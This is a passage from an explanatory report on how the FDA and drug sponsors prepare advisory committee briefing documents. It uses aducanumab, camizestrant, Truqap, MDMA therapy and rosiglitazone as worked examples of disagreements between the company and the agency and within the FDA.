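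The FDA replied on the day of the approval in a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021). Dunn acknowledged that the committee had rejected Study 302 as primary evidence, largely because it conflicted with Study 301. He explained that further discussion of this uncertainty had led the FDA to accelerated approval, which it had considered earlier in the drug's development. He called the members' comments an important source of input. The agency's reviewers were less conciliatory in their own documents and disputed the committee's conclusions at length, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*.

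Biogen took the drug off the market in 2024 and cited financial reasons, as Gutis (2020) noted in an update to *Aducanumab Setback*.

Neither format would have prevented the dispute over the approval, because members can only judge the case presented in the documents and questions they receive. In November 2020, nobody argued for approval on the basis of plaque removal. The FDA could have called a second meeting with a new briefing, but it did not have to.

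### What the two inquiries found

The internal review began after Public Citizen (2020) complained about the "unprecedented close collaboration" between the agency and the company. The FDA's Office of Medical Policy studied the records, interviewed six staff members and finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval.

The review found that the collaboration had gone beyond the norm in some respects but was consistent with the FDA's public health mission, given the lack of treatments for Alzheimer's disease and the unusual pair of trials. It was more critical of how the agency handled the dispute between its neurology reviewers and statisticians, which had not reached senior managers early enough. It also concluded that the combined document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance" and recommended the format only when there is "a unified FDA perspective on the data". Staff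 in the cancer office told the review team they would have hesitated to use it during an internal disagreement.

The House committees judged the collaboration more harshly than the internal review had when they reported in December 2022, after an 18-month investigation. The review had justified the close work partly by Dunn's belief that Study 302 might be "a home run". The committees rightly objected that the FDA had agreed to the joint analysis before anyone had done the work needed to support that belief. An agency may sensibly help a company understand a confusing result, but its reviewers will find it harder to be impartial about an analysis they helped produce.

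The two inquiries agree about the document itself, and the FDA's finding carries particular weight because the agency was criticising itself. The committees asked the FDA to write a protocol covering when a combined document is appropriate, how much agreement among reviewers it requires and how much its authors may collaborate. In August 2022, the FDA told them that it was still implementing its own recommendations. The 2024 draft guidance settles the question of collaboration for cancer products, but it sets no condition about agreement among reviewers, which was the internal review's central condition.

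Biogen denied wrongdoing in 2021 and welcomed a formal review of its dealings with the FDA, according to Drug Discovery Trends' *Why FDA’s approval of aducanumab was unprecedented*. After the committee's votes, Samantha Budd Haeberlein, who led the drug's clinical development, told Alzforum that the recommendation had "disregarded clinical evidence and patient experience". She defended the company's data and statistical methods and promised to answer the committee's statistical questions. Her reply did not address how Biogen and the FDA wrote the document.

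### The arguments over combining

Pazdur wanted the combined document to become standard for cancer meetings, mainly for practical reasons. Members get a shorter text and can see the company's claims and the FDA's assessment of them on one page. The cancer office reports positive feedback from its committee, but it introduced the format and so is not the most neutral source. The argument is still persuasive because many former drug committee members admit to spending only a few hours on both documents.

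The combined document is voluntary, but at a cancer committee meeting Pazdur told companies that did not want one to "be prepared" to explain why, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Expects Joint AdComm Briefing Document, Oncology Chief Says*. A company with an application under review might not feel free to refuse.

Pink Sheet reported that Alexander, who had sat on the aducanumab committee, considers the combined document risky and cites that experience. His objection is strong against a document that the company and the FDA negotiate, but weaker against the oncology procedure, which prevents the exchange of drafts that caused much of the trouble in 2020. Pink Sheet read the 2024 guidance as an attempt to distinguish the oncology format from the aducanumab document.

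Even under the oncology rules, the sponsor could still frame the discussion. The combined document opens with a description of the trial that both the sponsor and the FDA build on, and the sponsor fills in the template first. If the sponsor also supplies that description, the FDA has to argue against a framing that committee members have already read. In a separate document, FDA reviewers can begin with whatever they consider most important. A reviewer who believes the main problem is missing data can discuss it on page one, whereas in a template it might come under the fourth heading.

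Sponsors have different worries, which Nathan Gede, an executive at 3D Communications, describes in *To Join Or Not To Join*. They dislike the earlier deadline, the page limit and the lack of any chance to respond to the FDA's points before members read them. Gede's firm works for sponsors, but his account of their reluctance is plausible. All three worries arise because companies often do not know exactly which issues the FDA will raise until they receive its document. They therefore write long documents to cover every possibility.

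The complaint that the sponsor can't reply to the FDA in writing applies almost equally to separate documents. The lack of a reply probably hurts the sponsor more in a combined document, because the FDA has the last word on every issue and not just at the end. The page limit is a more serious problem for a sponsor that has to guess which issues the FDA will raise. Thirty-five pages should be plenty for three known issues but may not be enough for ten possible ones.

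Gede would prefer the practice of the FDA's device centre. As he describes it, the centre and the manufacturer exchange draft summaries and comment on each other's before the panel sees them. He also suggests that sponsors would accept earlier deadlines and page limits if the FDA told them more about the issues in advance. This second idea seems much better, because it would deal with most of the uncertainty without letting the company influence the agency's text.

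### Two choices that the debate runs together

The decision about combining documents involves two choices, though people who argue about it usually treat it as one. The first is how many documents members receive, and the second is whether the authors write independently or negotiate the text. The FDA has used all four combinations, if Gede's account of the device centre is right.

| | Authors write independently | Authors exchange drafts |
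|---|---|---|
| **Two documents** | Standard procedure for drugs | Device centre |
| **One document** | Point/Counterpoint in oncology | Aducanumab, 2020 |

The number of documents mostly affects how easily committee members can read and compare the accounts. A combined document is shorter and puts opposing claims side by side, but it forces the company and the agency into the same structure. A careful reader can still overcome a poor layout.

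How the documents are drafted affects whether the agency's account is a real check on the company's. If the company sees the FDA's criticisms in draft, it can reword its claims to avoid them or try to persuade the reviewers to soften them. Some of those changes will be improvements, but committee members cannot tell which, because they see only the final text. They also cannot see any disagreement that the company and the agency negotiated away during drafting, however the final text is laid out.

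One clear advantage of exchanging drafts is that each side can catch the other's factual mistakes before they reach the committee. The two sides could get this benefit without negotiating. The FDA could send the sponsor its finished text, invite a list of factual errors, and publish the list with its response. This might take only a few days, and everyone could see what had changed. Neither the standard procedure nor the oncology guidance provides for it.

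FDA reviewers' writing is not fully independent under either procedure, because they read the sponsor's text before they finish their own. A more serious threat to independence can arise before anyone starts writing. By the autumn of 2020, the neurology reviewers had spent a year analysing the trials with Biogen. Two separate documents would have shown who wrote each paragraph, but the FDA's would probably still have agreed with Biogen's on most points. The oncology procedure would have kept the company away from the FDA's responses, but would not have made the neurology reviewers bring in the statisticians any sooner.

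The aducanumab case cannot show whether one combined document is worse than two separate ones, because the FDA departed from its usual practice in several ways at once. The combined document was probably the least harmful of these departures.

### When each format fits

A combined document works best when the dispute is narrow and the company and the agency both know in advance what it is about. This is often true of cancer meetings, where the trials tend to use familiar measures, such as survival or the time until a tumour grows, and the standing members can get used to the template. The FDA's reviewers should also agree among themselves, because otherwise the agency's sections will either hide the disagreement or become too complicated to follow. The sponsor needs to know the issues at least eight weeks ahead, or it will waste its 35 pages guessing what they are.

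Separate documents are safer when the authors disagree about which evidence matters. In the aducanumab case, Biogen wanted the committee to look at Study 302 largely on its own, while Massie thought that Study 301 counted heavily against it. Even a neutral-looking description of the trials would have taken a side by choosing which one to describe first and how fully to describe the other. Separate documents also make more sense when reviewers have worked closely with the sponsor on the analysis, because readers then have more reason to ask who wrote what. An agency using paired briefings for the first time might also do better to start with two documents, since it will not yet know which issues belong in a template.

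The company and the agency should draft independently in either format. The people running the process should give up a convenient layout if keeping it would mean letting the company see the agency's text in draft. Members can manage an inconvenient layout, but they can't recover an objection that the authors removed before the document reached them.

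## Finding where the two accounts disagree, with worked examples

A reader with both accounts can first check whether the company and the agency give the same figure for the main result. If they do, their disagreement is about what the figure means, and recalculating it will not help. If the figures differ, the reader should check for differences in definitions, dates or denominators before suspecting a mistake.

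Disagreements between a sponsor and the FDA mostly fall into six kinds. They are worth telling apart because different things would settle them.

| Kind of disagreement | What the two sides dispute | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The data themselves | What happened, or who said what | The original records |
| The choice of analysis | Which calculation suits the data | Running both and finding out why they differ |
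| Missing data or broken blinding | Whether gaps, or patients' guesses about their treatment, distorted the result | Sometimes a reanalysis, often only a new trial |
| The meaning of an endpoint | Whether a measured change matters to patients | Judgement, helped by longer follow-up |
| The counting of harms | Which events to include and how to compare groups | Showing both counts with their definitions |
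| The amount of evidence | Whether to act now or wait | Judgement about which mistake would be worse |

In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is receiving the treatment. The blinding breaks if they can guess.

The cancer committee's meeting of 30 April 2026 is a good place to practise, because AstraZeneca brought two drugs and both briefing documents use the combined format. The camizestrant document, which the FDA (2026) posted two days earlier, has 68 pages of main text, in which passages headed "The Applicant's Position" alternate with passages headed "The FDA's Position". The FDA alone wrote the statement of the meeting's purpose near the front, which includes five numbered concerns. Members therefore met the agency's objections before AstraZeneca's case, so a sponsor that fills in the template first does not necessarily frame the discussion.

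### The comparison missing from the camizestrant trial

AstraZeneca and the FDA agree on the main result of SERENA-6, a median progression-free survival of 16.0 months versus 9.2, and that it was statistically significant. They disagree on whether it matters clinically. AstraZeneca called it a clinically meaningful 56 percent reduction in the risk of progression or death, while the FDA was uncertain whether it was meaningful.

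The FDA's doubt comes from the trial's design. All the patients were taking an aromatase inhibitor, which reduces the body's production of oestrogen, together with a drug that slows cell division. Once the blood test found the mutation, which makes tumours resistant to aromatase inhibitors, half the patients switched from the inhibitor to camizestrant and half carried on as before. But doctors have to choose between switching to a new drug at that point and waiting until scans show growth. SERENA-6 had no group that received camizestrant later, since the protocol did not allow patients in the control group to move to it when their cancer progressed.

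Suppose one patient stays on her old treatment for nine months, until her cancer grows, and then gets eight months of disease control from a new drug. Another switches to the new drug at once and gets sixteen months. The first patient's disease was controlled for seventeen months, one month longer than the second's, but her progression-free survival is only nine months because it is measured to the first progression. If the new drug had given her only three months after progression, switching early would have been better. We cannot tell from SERENA-6 which of these cases is closer to the truth.

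AstraZeneca argued that waiting gives poor results. It cited trials of two similar drugs, elacestrant and imlunestrant, in which patients whose cancer had already progressed went a median of only 3.8 and 3.9 months before it progressed again. The FDA objected that patients in different trials are not comparable, and that those patients took the drugs alone, whereas patients in SERENA-6 kept taking the drug that slows cell division. Both objections are sound, but they show only that the value of waiting is unknown.

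Both sides also drew on an earlier academic trial, PADA-1, which tested the same idea with an older drug, fulvestrant. AstraZeneca reported that patients who switched early went 11.9 months without progression, against 5.7 months for those who did not. Control patients who switched after progression then gained a median of only 3.5 months. The FDA replied that the 3.5-month figure covered 47 of the 87 control patients, who were probably not typical. It pointed to another PADA-1 measure, the time until patients had stopped both parts of their treatment or died. The medians for that measure were 11.9 and 10.6 months, with a hazard ratio of 1.02, practically no difference.

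The FDA called this measure exploratory and listed several reasons for caution. But it is closer to the choice doctors face than anything AstraZeneca cited, and AstraZeneca left it out of its account of PADA-1. A committee member who read only the company's document would have taken PADA-1 as clear support for switching early.

AstraZeneca's other main argument was that the benefit lasted into the next treatment. The median time to a second progression or death (PFS2) was 25.7 months with camizestrant and 19.1 months in the control group, with a hazard ratio of 0.63. The FDA again accepted the figures but not the interpretation. By the second progression, patients in the camizestrant group would have received two new treatments and control patients only one. Doctors also chose the second treatment themselves, so PFS2 mixes the effect of camizestrant with the effects of the next treatment.

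AstraZeneca's table of later treatments supports this objection. Of the 117 control patients who had further treatment, only 15 received one of the newer hormone drugs, the group that includes camizestrant. The later treatments followed medical guidelines, as AstraZeneca stressed, but so few patients received a drug like camizestrant that the control group cannot show what would have happened if its patients had received one later.

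The company and the agency also disagreed about the blood test. After about two months, the mutated tumour DNA had fallen by a median of 100 percent in the camizestrant group and risen by 67 percent in the control group. AstraZeneca took this as confirmation that the drug hits its target. The FDA did not accept it as evidence of clinical benefit, partly because about a fifth of the results were missing in each group. According to AgencyIQ's *ODAC meeting Part 1* (2026), the FDA had already made clear in its 2024 guidance on treatments intended to cure solid tumours that it was not ready to accept tumour DNA in the blood as a validated substitute for clinical results.

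### Smaller disputes in the same document

Two of the disputes about facts concerned the FDA's earlier advice. AstraZeneca wrote that in 2021 the agency had "generally agreed" with the trial's population, design and endpoints. The FDA added that it had also asked the company to justify switching treatment in patients whose disease had not progressed. The agency had also warned AstraZeneca that it would not accept PFS2 as a measure of efficacy, but its passages date the warning to February 2021 in one place and November 2024 in others. The minutes and letters could settle both points, so committee members should not have to weigh them as matters of opinion.

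The FDA (2026) published a list of errata alongside the briefing document, with corrections by both sides. The FDA had written that it "cautioned" AstraZeneca about the early switch, and changed this to say that it had requested a rationale. It also corrected a sentence that called a heart-rhythm case fatal. Targeted Oncology (2026) reported the case as nonfatal. Committee members who read only the original text could have believed that the drug combination had caused a death.

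AstraZeneca used the errata to respond to the FDA. The agency had objected to a chart title that implied doctors routinely test for the mutation during the first treatment. The company changed the title, and the FDA then replaced its objection with a statement of agreement. The FDA had also disputed the company's claim that these patients had no established standard treatment after progression, and AstraZeneca changed it to say that there was no dominant one. The errata therefore gave the sponsor a written right of reply, limited to wording, that the oncology guidance does not clearly provide.

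The most striking difference between the two sides' numbers was in the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover electrically. A long interval can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The interval also lengthens as the heart slows, so analysts correct it for heart rate. Camizestrant lowers the heart rate by a median of 14 beats a minute, so the result depends heavily on the correction method. At the proposed dose, a correction based on each patient's own readings gave an average increase of 3.0 milliseconds, while a standard formula gave 16 milliseconds.

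AstraZeneca relied on the individual correction, citing international guidance, and concluded that the drug had no clinically relevant effect on the interval. The FDA thought this method could underestimate the effect of a drug that slows the heart so much. It said the data were insufficient, but did not claim that 16 was the right answer. It was particularly worried about combining camizestrant with ribociclib, a cancer drug that also lengthens the interval, because only 23 patients in SERENA-6 had taken the two together.

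The heart-rhythm case came from an earlier trial of this combination. AstraZeneca attributed it to other causes, including the patient's medical history, vomiting and other medicines. The FDA's reviewers examined the patient's heart tracings themselves and concluded that the case was related to the trial drugs.

Missing data mattered most in the questionnaires about patients' symptoms and daily lives. AstraZeneca reported that camizestrant delayed a decline in overall quality of life by more than a year at the median. The FDA noted that fewer than 55 percent of eligible control patients completed the questionnaires after week 20. Patients whose cancer is growing may be more likely to stop answering, and the control group progressed faster, so the gaps could distort the comparison. AstraZeneca had already addressed this concern by reporting that patients who answered at least one question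 resembled the trial population as a whole, which is reassuring about who started answering but is little evidence about who stopped.

AstraZeneca and the FDA also counted harms differently. The company reported visual effects in 31.6 percent of patients on camizestrant. The FDA added two diagnoses, called the group "visual disturbances" and reported 34 percent. Readers can ignore this difference, since both sides agreed that the episodes were usually brief and mild.

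The disagreement about severe side effects is harder to resolve. Severe side effects occurred in 60.0 percent of the camizestrant group and 45.8 percent of the control group. Patients stayed on camizestrant longer, a median of about ten months against six, and AstraZeneca found the groups broadly balanced after adjusting for time on treatment. The FDA rejected the adjustment because patients experience the total burden of side effects. A patient can use AstraZeneca's calculation to judge how bad an average month will be and the FDA's to judge the chance of a severe problem during the whole treatment, so the committee was better off having both.

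The remaining question is how much evidence is enough. AstraZeneca described the survival data as 30 percent mature and the FDA as 58 percent, though both counted the same 95 deaths. The company divided them by all 315 patients, and the agency by the 165 deaths planned for the final analysis, which AstraZeneca expects in about 2028. The hazard ratio for death so far is 0.87, with an uncertainty range of 0.57 to 1.30, which is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a moderate harm.

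The FDA acknowledged that it does not usually require evidence of longer survival before approving drugs for this disease. It wanted survival data here because they could show whether switching early helps in the long run, whatever treatments patients take afterwards. The trial may never show this, because even if camizestrant cut the rate of death by 30 percent, the final analysis would have only a 63 percent chance of detecting the reduction. AstraZeneca chose the trial's design, though it could reasonably object that the FDA was asking for something the trial was not designed to show.

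### Truqap: an accepted comparison with a smaller effect

In the afternoon the committee considered Truqap (capivasertib), which was already on the market for a type of breast cancer. AstraZeneca wanted to add it to abiraterone, a standard hormone treatment, for prostate cancer that has spread but still responds to hormone therapy. The trial, CAPItello-281, enrolled only men whose tumours lacked PTEN, a protein that normally restrains growth.

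For this drug, the FDA (2026) published a 95-page combined document with a slightly different layout. The agency's passages have their own numbered headings, including "Historical Context" and "Lack of Supportive Evidence From Other Trials", which AstraZeneca is unlikely to have chosen. Reviewers can evidently add the headings they need in a combined document.

The company and the FDA again agreed on the main figures. The median time until scans showed progression or the patient died was 33.2 months with Truqap and 25.7 months without it. The hazard ratio was 0.81, so the rate of progression or death was 19 percent lower with Truqap. The FDA considered this effect smaller than those that supported all its previous approvals for this stage of the disease.

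The reviewers also called the trial "overpowered", meaning that it was large enough to detect an effect too small to matter much. When about 80 percent of the patients had enrolled, AstraZeneca raised the number of events needed for the main analysis from 331 to 386. With 386 events, any hazard ratio of 0.82 or lower would be statistically significant, and the trial's result just met that threshold. The FDA accepted that the company had changed the number properly, but argued that a significant result makes an effect of zero unlikely and doesn't show that the effect is large. AstraZeneca had planned for a hazard ratio of 0.70 and a gain of about 14 months, roughly twice the gain it found.

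AstraZeneca interpreted the result differently. Patients on abiraterone alone had progressed sooner than the 33 months the company had assumed, which it took as further evidence that men with these tumours do badly on existing treatment. The FDA replied that its standards are the same whatever the prognosis. Most of the men had mild symptoms or none, and they could expect to take the combination for years. If a patient was doing well, his doctor could not tell whether Truqap was helping or whether abiraterone alone would have been enough. This is true of any drug added to an effective one, as the FDA conceded, but it matters more when the added drug has serious side effects. According to the company announcement carried in UroToday's *Truqap (capivasertib) recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*, 12.3 percent of patients on Truqap had a severe rash and 10.3 percent had severely raised blood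 sugar.

The two sides interpreted the time until patients started chemotherapy differently. The median was 46.8 months with Truqap and 32.9 months without it, which AstraZeneca called a meaningful delay. The FDA noted that side effects such as infections and anaemia might make patients too ill for chemotherapy, in which case part of the delay could be a sign of harm. Nobody can tell from the medians alone which explanation is right. It would help to find out why each patient who needed chemotherapy did not start it sooner.

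They also disagreed about the control treatment. Guidelines had come to favour adding chemotherapy to hormone treatment for fit patients whose cancer had already spread widely at diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the men in the trial had widespread disease. The FDA thought Truqap's advantage might have been even smaller against this stronger combination. AstraZeneca defended abiraterone as a recommended treatment that allowed a clean test of what Truqap adds. The trial did provide that test, and the FDA's view of how Truqap would compare with the stronger combination remains a guess.

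AstraZeneca also divided the patients by how completely their tumours had lost PTEN. The company made this division after the trial had started producing results and described the analysis as exploratory. For patients with total loss, Doherty (2026), in *FDA ODAC*, reported medians of 34.1 and 22.1 months and a hazard ratio of 0.68. These figures look much better, and there is a biological explanation, but researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one with an impressive result.

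The accounts of the FDA's earlier advice differ more in tone than in substance. AstraZeneca wrote that at a meeting in January 2025 the agency had "raised significant concerns". The FDA added that it had "strongly recommended not submitting" the application. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the FDA's shows committee members how unusual the application was.

### Numbers, meaning and the two votes

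The table sorts the main disputes in both briefing documents.

| Dispute | AstraZeneca | FDA | About numbers or meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camizestrant: first progression | 16.0 against 9.2 months is a meaningful gain | Same figures, but no test of switching later | Meaning |
| Camizestrant: second progression | 25.7 against 19.1 months shows a lasting benefit | Same figures, but later treatments confuse the result | Meaning |
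| Camizestrant: QT interval | Up 3.0 milliseconds | Up 16 by another method, so the data are insufficient | Numbers |
| Camizestrant: visual problems | 31.6% | 34%, with two more diagnoses | Numbers |
| Camizestrant: severe side effects | Balanced after adjusting for time | 60.0% against 45.8% in total | Both |
| Camizestrant: maturity of survival data | 30% | 58% | Numbers, from the same deaths |
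| Truqap: progression | A gain of 7.5 months is meaningful | Same figures, but a small effect for this disease | Meaning |
| Truqap: time to chemotherapy | A delay of about 14 months is a benefit | Same figures, but side effects may explain part of it | Meaning |
| Truqap: control treatment | A recommended standard | Other treatment may be more active | Meaning |

Most of the differences in numbers are easy to explain, and only the one about the QT interval could substantially affect how doctors use a drug. The disputes that mattered most to the decisions were about how to interpret the results. An organiser who gave members reconciled figures before the meeting would save them time, but the members would still have most of their work to do.

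The committee voted 6 to 3 against camizestrant, even though it had a much larger effect on progression than Truqap. Members voted 7 to 1 in favour of Truqap, with one abstention (Doherty, 2026, *FDA ODAC Votes in Favor of Risk:Benefit Profile of Capivasertib Plus Abiraterone*). The most likely reason for the different outcomes is that the Truqap trial compared the two options a doctor has, adding the drug or leaving it out, so members had to decide whether a modest benefit was worth the side effects. With camizestrant, they lacked the comparison they needed, and a better hazard ratio was no substitute for it.

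Reports from the meeting support this reading. *Unique trial strategy muddies the ODAC waters for camizestrant* (Serebrov, 2026) says the discussion dealt more with the trial strategy than with the drug. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca's breast cancer pill hit with review delay after negative adcomm vote* quotes analysts at the investment bank Leerink Partners, who thought the committee members had not questioned the drug's underlying activity.

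The FDA also gave members a reason to vote no that had little to do with the patients in the trial. Mirat Shah, who led the agency's review team, told them that approval would endorse an unproven way of treating cancer, with "far-reaching implications for many future patients and many future trials" (Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca's camizestrant ambitions stumble as FDA panel rejects novel oral SERD proposal*). The agency feared that other companies would copy the design with more toxic drugs. This is a legitimate concern for a regulator, but it is a separate question from whether camizestrant helps the people who take it, and a member could answer the two differently.

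The votes are not strictly comparable, because the FDA asked different questions. For Truqap, it asked whether the benefit outweighed the risk. The camizestrant briefing document similarly asked whether the balance of benefit and risk was favourable, but in the questions for the meeting the FDA asked whether the trial had demonstrated a "clinically meaningful benefit". The new wording focused members on the main dispute. It also made the heart risks less relevant to the vote, although the reviewers had spent several pages on them.

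The FDA continued to review both drugs after the votes. BioSpace reported that the camizestrant decision was delayed after the meeting. AstraZeneca then presented updated SERENA-6 results at a cancer conference, hoping to persuade the agency, according to pharmaphorum's *ASCO26* (2026). The FDA was also still reviewing Truqap when AstraZeneca announced the favourable vote.

### MDMA-assisted therapy in two separate documents

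Committee members had separate briefing documents from the company and the FDA for the meeting of 4 June 2024 on Lykos's MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. The documents largely agreed on the main result. In both of Lykos's large trials, patients who received MDMA with psychotherapy improved more on a standard symptom scale than patients who received a placebo with the same psychotherapy. The FDA's reviewers accepted that difference but questioned how much of it came from the drug.

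Their main concern was broken blinding. MDMA has strong effects on mood and perception, so patients can usually tell whether they have taken it. *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD* (Mitchell et al., 2023) reported that about 94 percent of the MDMA group and 75 percent of the placebo group in the second trial guessed their group correctly. Patients who know they received a promising drug may expect to improve, and those who know they didn't may be disappointed. Either reaction could widen the difference in outcomes between the groups.

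Lykos used independent assessors who did not know which treatment a patient had received. This protects against assessors who favour the drug, but not against the effect of patients' expectations, because the assessors scored what the patients told them. Aducanumab had the same problem, because some patients could guess their treatment from the monitoring, but with MDMA it affected nearly everyone in the treated group.

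The two sides also differed over which effects to record. Investigators had not systematically recorded experiences such as euphoria as adverse events because they considered these effects favourable or neutral. The FDA wanted this information to judge the risk of abuse. Neither side's briefing document could have filled the gap, since no reanalysis could recover what the investigators had not written down.

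The committee voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment to be effective and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The separate format probably made little difference to these votes, because the main objections were easy to find and understand. The format would matter more in a case like camizestrant, where small differences in definition are spread over dozens of pages.

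### How far apart the accounts are when researchers measure them

The examples so far come from meetings with prominent disagreements. Researchers have also compared company and agency accounts systematically, but they used journal articles and press releases rather than briefing documents.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by the psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and his colleagues, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which companies had registered with the agency, with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36, which the agency had judged negative or questionable, 3 appeared as such, 11 appeared in a form that suggested a positive result, and 22 never appeared. As a result, 94 percent of the published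 trials looked positive, while the FDA had judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive. The articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of them positive, and all 15 were published in journals. Of the other 15, 7 were published as negative, 2 were published as positive, and 6 were not published. Reporting had improved, perhaps because companies were under pressure to register trials and post results, but more than half of the unsuccessful trials were still unpublished or misleadingly reported.

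Companies were even more selective when they announced rejections. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA published *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*. They studied 61 complete response letters from 2008 to 2013 and split them into 687 statements of what was wrong. The companies' press releases contained matching statements for only 14 percent of these. For 11 letters, the company issued no press release.

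Companies left out some serious points, so the low percentage can't be explained only by their cutting minor ones to fit a press release, which is much shorter than an FDA letter. The FDA had asked for a new clinical trial in 32 of the letters, and companies mentioned this in 19 cases. In seven letters it had noted a higher death rate among treated patients, which only one company disclosed.

Lurie's team could make the comparison because its members worked at the FDA, which kept most such letters confidential. In July 2025 the agency began publishing them, starting with about 200 from 2020 to 2024 for products it later approved. Many of these were already public in the files the agency releases after an approval. In September 2025 the FDA released 89 letters from 2024 onwards, including some for products it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly. The 89 included the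 Lykos letter, so outsiders could check the company's summary of the FDA's objections against the original.

The published letters make it riskier for a company to leave out an important objection, because investors and journalists can now check for it. The letters do not give the company's side of a scientific dispute, and the FDA removes confidential information before publishing them. A reader who treats a letter as the complete truth makes the same mistake as one who relies on a press release, but favours the agency instead of the company.

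None of these studies shows how selective companies are in briefing documents. A company writing a journal article can leave out a failed trial and expect few readers to notice. It has much less to gain from doing this in a briefing document, because the FDA already has the trial and can describe it to the same readers. AstraZeneca reported the same main results as the agency for both of its drugs, and even its disputed figures included enough detail for a reader to work out most of the differences. The company could still be selective in choosing outside evidence, as its account of PADA-1 shows. The journal and press-release figures therefore give a fair idea of how selective companies are when nobody is likely to answer them, but probably overstate how selective they are in a paired briefing. The size of the overstatement is unknown, because the FDA's replies and the company's expectation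 of them are part of every document a committee receives.

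## When the agency's own reviewers disagree

The agency's briefing document can also be selective, and it may leave out disagreements among the agency's own staff. In the disclaimer to its briefing document on Moderna's flu vaccine, the FDA (2026) warned members that such packages often contain individual reviewers' conclusions, which are not necessarily the final position of the reviewers themselves, their division or their office. The warning is not very useful, because members can't tell from it whether anyone disagreed.

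### How several reviews become one position

Each discipline at the FDA writes its own review of an application. Physicians assess benefits and harms, statisticians check the analyses, and other staff examine manufacturing and toxicology. Supervisors sign these reviews or write their own memos, and a division or office director makes the decision. Under the drug centre's "equal voice" policy, every discipline should be heard, and unresolved disagreements go to the next level of management.

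Many doubts remain after this process and become conditions of the approval. The FDA's *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum* (2026) on Moderna's vaccine records two concerns from the clinical reviewers' colleagues. A manufacturing reviewer noted that Moderna had measured antibodies using flu viruses grown in mammalian cells, which might favour its vaccine over the egg-based vaccines in the comparison. The statisticians found no statistically significant link between antibody levels and protection against one of the three flu strains. The FDA still approved the vaccine but wanted further studies on both points.

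Other doubts are missing from the summary. In four large trials, 29 people who received Moderna's vaccine died suddenly or without a specified cause, compared with 12 who received other flu vaccines. The reviewers thought the vaccine was unlikely to explain this difference, but they could not be certain without autopsies, and Moderna has committed to monitoring deaths after approval. Total deaths were nearly equal, at 102 and 97, and the executive summary of the June briefing document described deaths only as balanced. A committee member who read only the summary would not have known about the imbalance in sudden and unspecified deaths.

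### What becomes of a dissenting memo

Under a 2007 law, a finished scientific review of a new drug is the reviewer's own work. FDA managers may not alter it, and a reviewer who is overruled does not have to rewrite it. Managers who disagree can write a separate memo that reaches the opposite conclusion. FDA regulations also require the file on a significant decision to contain the recommendations of the employees responsible, any important differences of opinion, and how the agency resolved them. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish a summary that covers disagreements within the review team.

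These rules are more useful to people who study a decision later than to committee members, because the committee meets before the FDA decides and the duty to publish begins with the approval. None of the rules requires the FDA to include a dissenting memo in the briefing package.

Staff can also start a formal dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* describes the agency's 2009 guidance on such disputes, which the FDA updated in 2021. The guidance recommends that a formal dispute start only with a written submission, so that a record exists. It also suggests less formal routes, such as internal briefings or taking the question to an advisory committee. Each FDA centre decides whether to adopt these recommendations.

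An employee who is unhappy with the centre's answer can appeal. The Federation says this appeal goes to an office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. But in the best-known case, over the drug eteplirsen, the appeal went to a board inside the FDA and then to the Commissioner.

### Rosiglitazone: conflicting analyses in the open

The FDA showed its advisers an internal disagreement when they considered rosiglitazone (Avandia), GlaxoSmithKline's drug for type 2 diabetes. In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that, across 42 pooled trials, the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher with the drug. FDA statisticians, who had patient-level data, found an increase of about 40 percent in a broader group of heart problems. But most of the trials were short, and their investigators had not set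 out to study heart attacks. Larger and longer trials did not clearly confirm the risk.

At a joint meeting of two FDA advisory committees on 30 July 2007, David Graham, of the FDA office that monitors drugs already on the market, argued for withdrawing rosiglitazone. Officials in the office that approves new drugs considered the evidence less settled. The committee members voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of heart problems, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. They accepted much of Graham's evidence but rejected his recommendation. That distinction would have been harder to make if the FDA had given them only a compromise between the two offices.

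By the next meeting, in July 2010, the analyses conflicted even more. GlaxoSmithKline had completed RECORD, a trial that found no overall increase in deaths and hospital admissions from heart and circulatory problems among patients on rosiglitazone. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, went through the patient records and told the committee that the investigators had handled cases in ways that favoured the drug. Others at the agency gave the trial more weight. Graham presented a study of about 227,000 older patients, in which those on rosiglitazone had more strokes, heart failure and deaths than those on a related drug, pioglitazone, but not clearly more heart attacks.

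The 33 members could choose among several actions:

| Action | Votes |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the drug | 12 |
| Keep it, with stronger warnings and restrictions on its use | 10 |
| Keep it, with stronger warnings only | 7 |
| Keep it with no change | 3 |
| Abstained | 1 |

Withdrawal got more votes than any other option, but 20 members wanted to keep the drug in some form. In September 2010, the FDA restricted it to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs. It also ordered an independent re-examination of RECORD, largely because of the doubts Marciniak had raised. The re-examination broadly supported the trial's original result, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

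The rosiglitazone case therefore shows that dissenting reviewers don't always turn out to be right. Marciniak's objection was specific enough for others to test, and his main conclusion did not hold up well. The FDA still gained from hearing his objection, because the re-examination gave doctors and patients a much better reason to trust RECORD. But the open dispute may also have contributed to three years of restrictions that the agency later considered unnecessary.

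### Eteplirsen: a negative document and a sympathetic director

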